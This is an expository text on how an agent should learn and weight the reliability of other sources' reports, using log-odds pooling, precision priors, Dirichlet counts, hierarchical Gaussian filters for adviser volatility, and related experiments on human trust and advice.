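If every sender is calibrated and their evidence is independent, a confident sender should dominate in this way. But stated confidence is the sender's estimate of its evidence, while channel precision is the receiver's estimate of the source, so a cautious expert can state low confidence and still have high channel precision. The identity mapping in effect gives every source the highest possible channel precision, so stated confidence alone decides how much a report counts, and a source can gain influence just by stating a higher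 number.

None of the original simulations tests this. Each lookout's call follows from her belief through the same mapping she uses to understand the others, so she cannot choose to say something she does not believe. The agents also share a generative model, so a word means the same to speaker and listener. The newborn child and the agents without a language are exceptions only until they have learned. Çatal and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumed "full and honest collaboration", and they leave dishonesty and the discounting of untrusted agents to future work.

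### One false report

Suppose three agents report to a receiver with an even prior about whether A or B is true. Two honest agents have independent evidence and each report 0.8 for A. The third reports 0.999 for B, which is false. In log-odds for B, the honest reports contribute $-1.386$ each and the false one contributes $+6.907$:

$$-1.386 - 1.386 + 6.907 = 4.135$$

Together, the reports give B a probability of about 0.98. The two honest reports favour A by 16 to 1, but the false report favours B by 999 to 1. It would take five honest reports of 0.8 for A to outweigh it, or seven if the source had claimed 0.9999, which a liar can do just as easily. The error also spreads if the honest agents hear the other reports, because they too arrive at 0.98 for B and will report it in good faith in the next round.

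Now let the receiver multiply the third source's log-odds by 0.3 before adding them:

$$-1.386 - 1.386 + 0.3 \times 6.907 = -0.700$$

The probability of B drops to about 0.33. Any weight below 0.40 would have kept A ahead, but only if the receiver applied it to the third source alone. Scaling the total, which is all she could do if she heard only the combined reports, would make her less sure of B but never make A more probable than B.

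*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) gives a rule for combining beliefs that weights each sender. The receiver raises each sender's belief to the power of that sender's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them, so the weight works like the 0.3 above. Each receiver's weights must sum to 1, which stops agreeing reports from reinforcing each other. This constraint alone does not stop an overconfident source from swaying the result. With equal weights of one third, the three reports in the example still give B a probability of 0.80.

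Scaling also has a weakness, because a source that knows its weight can compensate by claiming higher confidence. At a weight of 0.3, a claim of 0.9999 brings B back to about 0.50. The receiver can instead replace the identity matrix with one that allows for error. Suppose she thinks the third source names the wrong option one time in five, whatever confidence it states. Her mapping for that source then has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, and a report of 0.999 for B becomes $0.999 \times 0.8 + 0.001 \times 0.2$, or about 0.80. The source's report can never count for more than 4 to 1, however certain it claims to be. The table shows the receiver's probability for B under each rule when she takes both honest reports at face value.

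| Treatment of the false report | Source claims 0.999 | Source claims 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mapping | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Log-odds multiplied by 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Mapping with 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The cap is the safer choice against a liar, but it also limits an honest source to 4 to 1 on the occasions when its evidence is overwhelming. Scaling suits a source that exaggerates all its evidence by about the same factor. If the source may instead be saying the opposite of the truth, a cap is the better fit, because even a small chance of that limits what any single report can establish.

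### Learning to discount overconfidence

People seem to give others' stated confidence a lot of weight at first. In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, Hofmans and van den Bos (2025) asked participants to estimate the percentage of blue mushrooms in a forest from a sample of either 5 or 45. Participants then saw another person's estimate, with a confidence rating of low, medium or high, and could revise their own. The researchers modelled the other person's estimate as a second sample of unknown size and used the revisions to infer how large participants took that sample to be. Sample size serves as a precision here because a larger sample leaves less uncertainty about the percentage.

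In the second of two experiments, with 68 participants, people behaved as if a peer had seen 55 mushrooms when the peer's confidence was low, 149 when it was medium and 241 when it was high (medians). On the same scale, their own sample counted as 145 mushrooms when they had seen 5, and as 270 when they had seen 45. A highly confident peer could therefore carry more weight than a participant's own small sample. The best-fitting model also included a tendency to keep the first estimate and ignore the peer altogether. This tendency weakened as the peer's confidence rose.

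Participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not have learned this weighting from the peers' record in the task. Hofmans and van den Bos suggest that confidence reports can be a reliable guide to how much weight social information deserves. That may hold for their experiment, where the ratings came from real earlier players, but stated confidence is a much weaker guide when the speaker wants to persuade.

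Their model nevertheless has the component that a more careful receiver needs. It gives the peer's estimate a basic weight, plus a slope that sets how much each step up in stated confidence adds to that weight. A receiver who finds that confident peers are no more accurate than hesitant ones should reduce the slope to zero.

For probability reports, the corresponding slope is the multiplier on the log-odds. The receiver can learn it by keeping a record of what a source claimed and what turned out to be true, then choosing the multiplier $\omega$ under which the recorded outcomes are most probable. For a source that always states the same confidence $c$ and proves right with frequency $f$, the answer is simple:

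$$\omega = \frac{\ln\,[f/(1-f)]}{\ln\,[c/(1-c)]}$$

If a source keeps claiming 0.999 confidence but is right only 89 percent of the time, $\omega$ is about 0.3, the weight in the example. A calibrated source gets a weight of 1, one that understates its evidence gets more than 1, and one whose claims are unrelated to the truth gets 0.

Extreme overconfidence shows up quickly in such a record. A source whose 0.999 confidence was justified would have about a 2 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent reports, while a source that is right 89 percent of the time would have about a 90 percent chance. The receiver can detect overconfidence this way only if it can tell the sources apart and eventually finds out what was true.

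A receiver can check a report by looking for herself, but this check may not be independent, because she may have learned to interpret what she sees from other agents' reports. In another simulation, Friston and colleagues gave one lookout a working auditory mapping and an untrained visual one, so that she had to learn to see while the others named what was there. After about 64 episodes, her inferences were indistinguishable from theirs. A novice who could not hear the others still lacked that skill after 512 episodes. If the others had consistently called foes friends, the novice who heard them would have learned to see foes as friends, and what she saw would then have matched their false reports.

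## Learning a source's precision when its reports can be checked

Suppose agent A can check agent B's reports independently, which the novice could not do with the lookouts because they had taught her to see. B reports a distance, A uses the report, and A later measures the distance exactly. Assume also that B's quality never changes. A can then record the error of each report (the report minus the truth) and treat the list of errors as evidence about B.

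*Precision estimation and second-order errors in cortical circuits* (2023) observes that most work on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly corrects its predictions, treats precision as a fixed parameter if it considers precision at all. A fixed precision may be reasonable for an eye that has had a lifetime to calibrate, but it doesn't help an agent decide how much weight to give a stranger's reports.

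### From errors to a precision

As in the case of mismatched agents, the precision with the lowest expected log loss is one over the mean squared error, $\pi^* = 1/\mathbb{E}[e^2]$, with $e$ now standing for B's error. (A single precision can't tell a steady offset from random scatter.)

Trusting a source too much increases A's loss more than trusting it too little by the same factor. If A uses $\rho$ times the best precision, its extra loss per report is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho - 1 - \ln\rho)$. This is 3.35 when the precision is ten times too high and 0.70 when it is ten times too low. By this measure, a receiver unsure of the precision should lean towards the lower value.

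A doesn't know B's mean squared error, only the errors so far. Suppose the first five are 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their squares average 0.032, which would give a precision of about 31. But the same method would have given 100 after the first report alone, and infinity if that report had been exactly right. A needs a prior to avoid inferring such high precision from so little evidence.

The usual choice is a Gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, which is proportional to $\pi^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\pi}$ and has mean $\alpha/\beta$. An error $e$ from normally distributed noise has a likelihood proportional to $\pi^{1/2}e^{-\pi e^2/2}$. Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution, with $\tfrac{1}{2}$ added to the shape and $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ added to the rate. After $n$ errors, the mean precision is

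$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = \frac{\alpha + n/2}{\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum e^2}.$$

If A starts with a shape of 2 and a rate of 2, its mean precision is 1. The five errors raise the shape to 4.5 and the rate to 2.08, so the mean precision rises to about 2.2. This is far below 31 because the prior counts as much as four earlier errors whose squares sum to 4, and the squares of the five new errors sum to much less.

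B's next report is off by 3. The shape rises to 5, the rate jumps to 6.58 and the mean precision falls to about 0.76, which is below its starting value. B would need 20 more reports as accurate as the first five to bring the mean back to 2.2. The drop is steep because normal noise with a precision of 2.2 almost never produces an error of 3, so the error can be accounted for in this model only by lowering the precision. The estimate would fall less in a model that allowed for an occasional blunder.

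### Counting reports

For categories, A keeps counts. Active-inference models give each cell of the likelihood matrix a Dirichlet count, named after the standard prior for a set of probabilities that sum to 1. It records how often the agent has met that combination of state and message, on top of a starting value. If $a_{ij}$ is the count for message $i$ in state $j$, the matrix is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_k a_{kj}}.$$

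In the learning rule given by *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the agent adds a total of 1 to the row for each observation it makes, divided among the columns according to its belief about the state. If A has seen the truth, the whole count goes into one cell and the update is exactly Bayes' rule. If A has only inferred the state, the rule is an approximation because the true posterior is no longer a Dirichlet distribution, as *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) points out. A can then also infer the wrong states and add counts to the wrong columns, a failure that *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes.

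Suppose there are two boxes and A starts with a count of 1 in every cell. Over ten rounds in which the object is in the left-hand box, B says "left" eight times. The counts in that column are now 9 and 3, so A puts the probability of a correct report at 0.75. If B then names the wrong box ten times in a row, the estimate falls to 9/22, or 0.41. But if A had first seen 100 rounds with 80 correct reports, the same ten errors would have lowered its estimate only from 0.79 to 0.72.

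This inertia is appropriate as long as B's quality is constant, but it would also make the agent slow to lose trust in a source that built up a good record and then began to lie. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* says its rule is appropriate under the same condition, because the counts can only grow and the agent's confidence in its matrix grows with them. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that beliefs become entrenched unless the modeller lets old counts decay.

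Friston and colleagues build in such a decay. After adding a full count, their agents multiply the whole matrix by $\eta/(\eta+1)$, with $\eta = 32$, so the total settles at 32. Each count loses about 3 percent of its value at every update, and 37 percent remains after 32 updates. Friston and colleagues describe these agents as young and impressionable.

The cap applies to the whole matrix, so its effect depends on the number of states. With two boxes, each column holds about 16 counts, and one error from a source with a perfect record lowers its estimated accuracy for that box to 0.94. With nine locations, each column holds about 3.6 counts, and one error lowers the estimate for that location to 0.78.

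Forgetting is worthwhile only if sources change, because it makes the estimate of an unchanging source less accurate. Suppose A keeps two counts for B, "right" and "wrong", with a cap of 32, and B is right 80 percent of the time. A's estimate will keep varying around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, however long the record gets. Without the cap, it would converge to 0.80.

### Low precision and uncertain precision

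The prior sets how much A trusts a stranger and how easily experience can change that trust. The table compares four receivers after the five small errors above and after a single error of 3 instead.

| Receiver | Shape, rate | Mean precision at the start | After five small errors | After one error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2, 0.2 | 10 | 16.1 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 2, 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
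| Wary | 2, 20 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Experienced | 200, 200 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The trusting receiver loses about 95 percent of its trust after one bad report, while the wary one needs 38 good reports before its mean precision reaches 1. This happens because squared errors accumulate in the rate, so good reports barely change it and mainly raise the shape, half a unit at a time. An initially wary agent is therefore slow to win over, whereas an initially trusting one can correct its mistake quickly, provided it sees the error.

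The neutral and experienced receivers have the same mean estimate of the source's precision, but only the experienced one knows that the source is mediocre. The neutral receiver gives an error of 3 or more a probability of about 4 percent, because the source might be bad. If it knew the precision was 1, that probability would be 0.3 percent.

The difference also matters when several reports arrive before any check. Suppose A's counts for B are 4 right and 1 wrong, and its counts for C are 400 and 100. A estimates the accuracy of both at 0.8, so a single report from either contributes odds of 4 to 1. Then each source observes the same two boxes twice, independently, and names the left-hand box both times. C's two reports together contribute almost 16 to 1, but B's contribute only 10 to 1. If B is less accurate than A thinks, both of its reports are less reliable than A assumed, so the second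 one adds less. Low precision alone doesn't call for this discount. A source that A knows to be right exactly 60 percent of the time contributes odds of 1.5 to 1 with every independent report, however many it makes.

### When checks are rare

If A can check only a random few of B's reports, it learns more slowly but without bias. The standard deviation of A's Gamma distribution over B's precision, as a fraction of its mean, is one over the square root of the shape. With a weak prior, this fraction is about 32 percent after 20 checks and 10 percent after 200. If A can check one report in a hundred, 20 checks take 2,000 reports.

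Checking a small share of reports may be enough to be useful. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, let a language model consult six advisers and gave it a memory of how reliable each one had been. The memory uses Bayesian regression on the model's internal representations of the questions and answers, so the system isn't an active-inference agent, but it too learns from verified outcomes. It gives every adviser an estimated one-half chance of being right until some evidence comes in. Verified outcomes for about 170 questions, fewer than 1 percent of the total, gave a clear gain over no feedback, and most of the eventual gain came well before full feedback.

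With full feedback, the memory protected the model against bad advice. When Feng and colleagues replaced half of the advisers' answers on the harder tasks with wrong ones, the model Qwen3-14B scored 71.6 percent with the complete system, 60.4 percent when it read the advice without the memory, and 66.5 percent when it worked alone. But the complete system also lets the model decline advice. When they removed that option and kept only the weights, the model did worse than it would have alone once most of the advice was wrong. The weights only rank the advisers against each other, which doesn't help much if all of them are bad. A precision avoids this problem because the receiver also compares it with the precision of its own prior.

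People also seem to need some way to check advice before they prefer accurate advisers. In one series of experiments in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants chose between an adviser who was more often right and one who agreed with them more often. Those who received feedback picked the agreeing adviser 17 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who did not. Without feedback, individuals ranged from always choosing the accurate adviser to always choosing the agreeing one.

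### When A checks only what it acts on

Often A can learn the truth only by acting on a report. If B says the object is at location 7, A can go there and find out, but if A ignores the report, it learns nothing about B. Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) defines it as feedback in which the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1.

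Suppose a trip is worthwhile only if B is right at least half the time, and A keeps making trips as long as its estimate of B's accuracy is at least one half. B is in fact right 70 percent of the time. If A starts with one count for "right" and one for "wrong", a single error on the first trip makes it stop, and it then gets no more evidence that could correct its estimate. The probability that A eventually gives up on this good source is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

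If A instead starts with four counts for "right" and one for "wrong", the probability drops to $(3/7)^4$, or about 3 percent. But A then takes longer to give up on a bad source. If B is right only 30 percent of the time, A makes 10 trips on average before giving up, compared with 2.5 from the neutral start.

The bias can arise even if A doesn't stop completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The option's true value is zero and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation and is negative 59 percent of the time. A negative early average keeps more weight in the final average because fewer later samples dilute it.

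Bayesian updating removes part of this bias. If A's prior correctly describes the range of options it might meet, its final belief equals the prior mean on average, because a rational agent can't expect new evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. But Denrell proves that most such learners end up below the prior mean when payoffs and prior are both normal and better beliefs lead to larger samples. The minority who end up above the prior mean are further from it, which balances the average. So an agent that gives up on B may have drawn the right conclusion from the evidence it had, and its mistake, if it made one, was to stop collecting more.

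*Why So Cynical?* reports an experiment on the same asymmetry in people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Participants who learned the outcome whether or not they trusted the stranger became less cynical than those who learned it only after trusting, or not at all. This supports feedback on both choices as a remedy, but it doesn't show that one-sided feedback caused the cynicism participants started with.

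One-sided checks can also corrupt the likelihood matrix. Suppose B classifies 100 apples, half of them sweet and half sour, and is right 80 percent of the time about each kind. A tastes only the 50 apples that B calls sweet and finds 40 sweet and 10 sour. If A adds only these to its starting counts of 1, the column for sweet apples holds 41 "sweet" reports and 1 "sour", and the column for sour apples holds 11 and 1. According to this matrix, B calls nearly every apple sweet, so a report of "sweet" multiplies the odds that an apple is sweet by only about 1.06, when the correct factor is 4.

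A heard B call the other 50 apples sour, but left those reports out because it didn't know whether the apples were actually sweet or sour. If A knows how common sweet apples are, it can include the reports by dividing each count between the two columns, but then it is relying on inferred states again. Otherwise it has to taste some of the apples that B calls sour.

### Asking in order to learn

An active-inference agent has a reason to test a source's reliability, because its expected free energy can include the information that a plan should yield about the model's own parameters, which Friston and colleagues call novelty. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025) gives the example of an agent that switches on a sensor solely to find out how reliable it is, although the paper's simulations don't use the novelty term. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) applies the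 idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which moves sometimes go wrong. Its agent already knows the noise level and actively learns how its opponent responds.

The novelty of another checked report from B depends mostly on how many A has already checked. If A's counts for B are 1 right and 1 wrong, A should learn 0.28 bits about B's accuracy from the next check. At 8 and 2 it should learn 0.066 bits, and at 80 and 20 it should learn 0.007. Novelty therefore draws A towards sources it hardly knows, and fades as A checks more of their reports, whether or not those sources prove accurate. Novelty also depends on whether A can check the report, since A would learn much less from one it could never compare with anything.

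How much weight to give novelty relative to other goals is harder to settle. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that the variant it analyses counts novelty twice, by adding it as a separate term to an expression that already contains it. The paper's results don't depend on this, but doubling the value of novelty could easily change whether A thinks a question is worth asking when asking it would set back A's other goals.

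Asmar and Kochenderfer's *Learning to Trust* (2025) uses no such bonus. Its agents can request suggestions about what to do next, but they ask only when they expect the answer to increase their reward. A number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the suggestions favour good actions, from 0 for random to 10 for nearly perfect. The learning agent doesn't know $\lambda$, so it keeps a belief over five possible values and updates it from the suggestions and its own observations. This is a harder test than A's because nobody marks each suggestion right or wrong.

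In a pursuit game where agents could ask for suggestions as often as they liked, an agent that learned $\lambda$ soon recognised a random suggester and asked it only 0.33 times per trial, while an agent that wrongly assumed a $\lambda$ of 5 asked 21.6 times. When the suggester's $\lambda$ was 5, the learning agent did about as well as the one that assumed the correct value from the start (−7.36 against −7.34 points per trial).

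Asmar and Kochenderfer then deducted one point per question in a different task, where the agent looks for valuable rocks. An agent that assumed a $\lambda$ of 5 earned 3.2 points per trial with a random suggester, when it could have earned 10.2 without advice. With the best suggester, it asked 2.65 times per trial and earned 11.8. The learning agents weren't confident enough in the suggester to spend a point on a first question, so they never asked and never found out how good even the best one was.

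## Sources that change, and receivers that misjudge the change

So far, B's quality has stayed constant. But sensors age and advisers change employers, and old reports then become a poor guide to new ones. Friston and colleagues' decaying counts are one answer, but they decay at the same rate whatever the source does. A receiver can do better if it estimates how fast the source is changing and forgets old reports at a matching rate.

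The hierarchical Gaussian filter is a Bayesian learning model that does this. Researchers have used it mainly to describe how people learn, including whether to follow advice. The filter only updates beliefs, and researchers add a separate rule to turn those beliefs into choices. Active inference draws on models of this kind. It also treats choosing an action as inference, as Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*.

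### Three levels of belief about an adviser

Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, give a version of the filter for advice. At the bottom is the accuracy of the advice on trial $k$, written $x_1$, which is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Above it is the adviser's fidelity, $x_2$, which is the tendency to give accurate advice. Fidelity is in log-odds, so 0 means that the adviser is right half the time and 2.2 means 90 percent of the time. At the top is volatility, $x_3$, which determines how much fidelity tends to move from one trial to the next. The receiver's generative model is

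$$P(x_1^{(k)}=1) = s\big(x_2^{(k)}\big),\qquad x_2^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_2^{(k-1)},\, e^{\kappa x_3^{(k)}+\omega}\big),\qquad x_3^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(k-1)},\, \vartheta\big),$$

where $s$ converts log-odds into a probability. Fidelity therefore takes a random walk, and the variance of each step depends on the current volatility. The constant $\omega$ sets the usual size of a step, $\kappa$ sets how strongly volatility changes it, and $\vartheta$ sets how fast volatility itself drifts.

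The receiver's beliefs about fidelity and volatility each have a mean $\mu$ and a precision $\pi$. Before each trial, it predicts that the advice will be accurate with probability $\hat\mu_1 = s(\mu_2^{(k-1)})$. It also lowers the precision of its belief about fidelity, because the adviser may have changed since the last trial:

$$\hat\pi_2 = \frac{1}{1/\pi_2^{(k-1)} + e^{\kappa\mu_3^{(k-1)}+\omega}}.$$

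Then it finds out whether the advice was right ($u=1$) or wrong ($u=0$), computes the prediction error $\delta_1 = u - \hat\mu_1$, and updates:

$$\pi_2 = \hat\pi_2 + \hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1), \qquad \Delta\mu_2 = \frac{\delta_1}{\pi_2}.$$

At every level of the filter, the change in a belief is proportional to the prediction error from the level below, multiplied by the precision of the input and divided by the precision of the belief. A receiver should therefore change its mind most when the evidence is precise and its current belief is vague.

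In the fidelity update the ratio is hard to see, because the outcome is a plain right or wrong. The term $\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)$ is the precision that one such outcome adds to the belief about fidelity. Dividing the prediction error by this term converts it approximately into log-odds, and the update becomes

$$\Delta\mu_2 = \frac{\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)}{\hat\pi_2+\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)} \times \frac{\delta_1}{\hat\mu_1(1-\hat\mu_1)}.$$

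The first fraction is the precision of the new evidence divided by the total precision, the same form as the share of the error in the Gaussian update for a distance report.

Suppose A thinks an adviser is right 80 percent of the time, and its belief about fidelity has a variance of 0.25. The adviser then gets one wrong. If A believes the adviser is stable and adds a variance of 0.05 for possible change, its estimate falls from 80 to 76 percent. If A believes the adviser is volatile and adds a variance of 1, its estimate falls to 63 percent. The drop is larger in the second case because A has less reason to think the adviser's past record still applies.

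To learn about volatility, the receiver compares how much its belief about fidelity has moved with how much it expected it to move:

$$\delta_2 = \hat\pi_2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_2} + (\Delta\mu_2)^2\right) - 1, \qquad \Delta\mu_3 \propto \frac{\delta_2}{\pi_3}.$$

The bracket adds the remaining uncertainty to the square of the move. If the assumed volatility is about right, this sum is on average close to A's uncertainty before the trial, so $\delta_2$ averages about zero. In the stable case above, the wrong advice gives a $\delta_2$ of about 0.13, whereas accurate advice would have given about −0.03. A surprise therefore makes A suspect that the adviser is changing and learn faster from the next outcome, while a predictable run of advice gradually slows A's learning.

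### Four ways to misjudge a source

A receiver can start with the wrong estimate of a source's fidelity. This error shrinks as the receiver observes outcomes, unless its belief is so precise that it barely learns from them.

A receiver can also revise its estimate too slowly or too quickly. The three receivers in the table hold volatility fixed and differ only in how much they expect fidelity to change between reports. Each estimates B's accuracy at 0.9 and has heard enough reports for its uncertainty to settle.

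| Assumed variance of each step | Estimated accuracy after one wrong report | Wrong reports in a row before the estimate drops below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

A receiver that expects B's reliability to change in large steps will lose trust in B after a single ordinary mistake, even if B is still right nine times out of ten. One that expects small steps will go on trusting B through ten wrong reports after B has broken down and is always wrong. How quickly a receiver should adjust its trust depends on how often sources like B change.

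The fourth error is a mistaken belief about volatility. A receiver may learn at a sensible pace on average but speed up at the wrong moments because it mistakes chance errors for a change in the source. A steady adviser who is right 60 percent of the time has about a 2.6 percent chance of being wrong on all of any given four trials. After such a run, the filter raises its volatility estimate, and for a while the receiver overreacts to each correct or incorrect report.

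A story in *Models of persecutory delusions* (Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt, 2019) combines several of these errors. A customer falls ill after eating a loaf his baker recommended and decides the baker knows nothing about bread. The next day he buys the other loaf, notices its pungent smell, and concludes the baker is trying to poison him. After that, he takes even a recommendation of good bread, which other customers also buy, as confirmation of his suspicion.

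The filter can reproduce the customer's overreaction to one bad outcome, and a belief so precise that good advice hardly shifts it. But it can't reproduce the last step, in which the customer treats accurate advice as evidence against the baker, because accurate advice always raises the filter's estimate of fidelity, if only slightly. Reproducing this step would require a model of what the baker is trying to achieve.

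### Advice from people whose incentives change

*Models of persecutory delusions* describes the two-person game that became the main experimental task in this literature. One player predicted the outcome of a two-option lottery. The other, the adviser, saw information that was right 80 percent of the time and recommended an option. The adviser's incentives changed during the game, so he sometimes benefited from misleading the other player. The researchers truthfully told players that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions could change. In later versions, participants all received the same sequence of advice through two-second videos, taken from trials in which the advisers had truly meant to help or mislead. Across several data sets, the filter accounted for players' choices better than the alternatives, including reinforcement learning models.

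An earlier control experiment suggests that people don't look for volatility in every source. The adviser was blindfolded and drew recommendations from prepared decks of cards, so the advice could still be wrong, but not because of anyone's intentions. According to Diaconescu and colleagues, participants did not appear to use changing estimates of the adviser's volatility. This would make sense if people expect motives to change more readily than decks of cards.

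In their own study, Diaconescu and colleagues made participants learn about the lottery as well as the adviser. They recruited 48 people and analysed data from 38. Each participant predicted the colour of a card on 160 trials. On each trial, they saw a video of the adviser, chose blue or green, bet between one and ten points on their choice, and then saw the card. The probability of each colour and the reliability of the advice changed independently, and each had stable and volatile phases. The advice was right on 56 percent of trials.

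Participants followed the adviser less often in volatile phases and bet fewer points. They rated the advice as 75 percent helpful when the adviser was stable and 50 percent when volatile. These results alone don't show that people estimate volatility, because an adviser who keeps switching to misleading advice may also be right less often. Better evidence comes from Diaconescu and colleagues' comparison of nine models, which estimated that a full three-level filter using both sources best described 63 percent of participants. The same model with volatility held fixed came second, at 15 percent. In simulations, a player who ignored volatility earned 21.6 points less on average, a modest loss in a game where the first bonus required 380.

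The winning model gives the advice a weight that depends on two precisions, one for the prediction about the advice ($\hat\pi_a$) and one for the participant's own prediction about the card ($\hat\pi_c$):

$$w = \frac{\zeta\,\hat\pi_a}{\zeta\,\hat\pi_a + \hat\pi_c}, \qquad \hat\pi_a = \frac{1}{\hat\mu_a(1-\hat\mu_a)}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the estimated accuracy of the advice, and $\hat\pi_c$ has the same form. Diaconescu and colleagues call this weighting arbitration. The precision is 11.1 for an adviser who is right either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and 4 for one who is right half the time. So a reliably misleading adviser rightly gets a high weight too, like the source that always named the empty box.

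The number $\zeta$ measures any extra reliance on the adviser, with a value of 1 meaning no bias. The participants' average, calculated on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to about 2.8. A typical participant would have given the advice about 74 percent of the weight when the two predictions were equally precise. People in this task behaved as if they weighted advice by its estimated reliability, but they relied on the adviser more than that reliability justified.

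The rule describes choices well but would be a poor one for a designer to copy. It takes a weighted average of the two probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the odds. Suppose A's own experience gives blue a probability of 0.9, and a useless adviser, right half the time, recommends blue. With $\zeta$ at 1, the adviser still gets 26 percent of the weight and pulls A's estimate down to 0.79, although the advice should have no effect. If the adviser is instead right 90 percent of the time, the average stays at 0.9, although two independent sources at 9 to 1 should together give odds of 81 to 1. Diaconescu and colleagues describe arbitration as consistent with Bayes' rule. Averaging by precision is the right way to combine two noisy measurements of the same continuous quantity, but not two probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome.

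Diaconescu and colleagues also scanned participants' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose as the model's weight shifted towards the advice. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the midbrain rose as it shifted towards the participant's own estimate. The analysis accounted for bet size, so the signals didn't simply reflect confidence. But the researchers computed the arbitration weight from fitted choices, and many other quantities could rise and fall with it. The correlation can help researchers decide where to look for a neural precision, but it doesn't show that neurons encode one. The study also had no non-social source for comparison, so it can't show that the activity in these regions is specific to trust.

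### A drug that makes beliefs about partners less stable

Mikus and colleagues intervened directly, using sulpiride, a drug that blocks D2-type dopamine receptors in the brain. According to several theories, dopamine regulates the precision of beliefs, and the researchers expected the drug to make beliefs about other people less precise. In a double-blind study, they gave 78 men either 800 milligrams of sulpiride or a placebo, and analysed data from 76.

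Each man played 25 rounds of an investment game with each of two partners. In every round he could invest up to 10 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner either evened out the two players' payoffs or kept everything. The partners were computer programs, one of which shared in 18 of the 25 rounds and the other in 7. The experimenters told participants that the partners were real people who had made their decisions weeks earlier. An investment therefore couldn't influence the partner, and participants had no reason to think that a partner might change their mind during the game.

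In this version of the filter, a single number for each participant, $\omega$, which Mikus and colleagues call belief volatility, sets how fast he seems to expect a partner's trustworthiness to drift. Sulpiride raised it by 0.65 standard deviations, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.09 to 1.28. Men who took the drug also changed their investments more from round to round. Since the partners' tendencies were fixed, these men were adjusting to changes that weren't happening. But the researchers found no credible difference in average investments or earnings.

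The estimates also illustrate a wrong starting level. On average, participants initially gave a partner a 0.67 probability of sharing, which was close to the truth for the generous partner (0.72) but far too high for the selfish one (0.28). Their beliefs about the selfish partner were also more volatile. Mikus and colleagues suggest that the drug had a larger effect with him partly because participants had more to learn about him.

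Other effects of the drug make the result harder to interpret. Sulpiride made participants' choices less consistent with their estimated beliefs and impaired their working memory. Someone who forgets earlier rounds will rely more on the latest one and look like a fast learner. When Mikus and colleagues included memory scores in the model, the estimated effect fell to 0.56 and its credible interval just included zero. The effect remained in carriers of a gene variant associated with higher dopamine availability, but each of the four combinations of drug and genotype had only 17 to 21 men. In separate one-round games, where there was nothing to learn, the researchers found no credible effect of the drug on how participants rewarded or punished others. This makes it less likely that the drug changed participants' general sensitivity to other people's behaviour.

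The experiment gives some causal evidence that dopamine affects how quickly people revise their beliefs about others. It doesn't show that dopamine carries a precision signal, because the researchers inferred precision from investments and didn't measure it in the brain. The participants were also learning how a partner behaves, not how reliable his reports are. People could use the same learning rule for both, but the study doesn't test whether they do.

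### Expecting others to keep changing

In *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*, Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who may develop unfounded beliefs that others intend to harm them misjudge volatility. They gave the adviser task to 18 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 19 people at high clinical risk and 19 healthy controls. A pie chart showed the true odds of the lottery on every trial, so participants had to learn only about the adviser. The adviser helped consistently at first, then began switching between helping and misleading.

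Hauke and colleagues compared the standard filter with a version in which the volatility estimate drifts towards a fixed level $m_3$, whatever the participant observes:

$$x_3^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x_3^{(k-1)} + 0.1\,(m_3 - x_3^{(k-1)}),\ \vartheta\big).$$

The drift alone closes a tenth of the remaining gap on each trial, so it closes half the gap in about seven trials. If $m_3$ is above the starting estimate, the receiver comes to see the adviser as more and more volatile. In simulations, agents with a high $m_3$ adapted faster when the adviser was switching between very helpful and very misleading advice, but then overreacted to the noisy advice that followed. Agents with a low $m_3$ failed to respond to real changes.

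The standard filter described the healthy controls better, and the drifting version described the first-episode patients better. Results for the people at high risk were mixed. Patients also had a higher $m_3$ than controls, which fits the hypothesis that they perceived growing volatility. However, the difference across the groups was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven parameters ($p = 0.14$). The same was true of the correlations between $m_3$ and symptoms, including the frequency of paranoid thoughts. Hauke and colleagues had predicted that firmly held delusions would go with slow learning and overly precise beliefs about volatility, but found no evidence of this.

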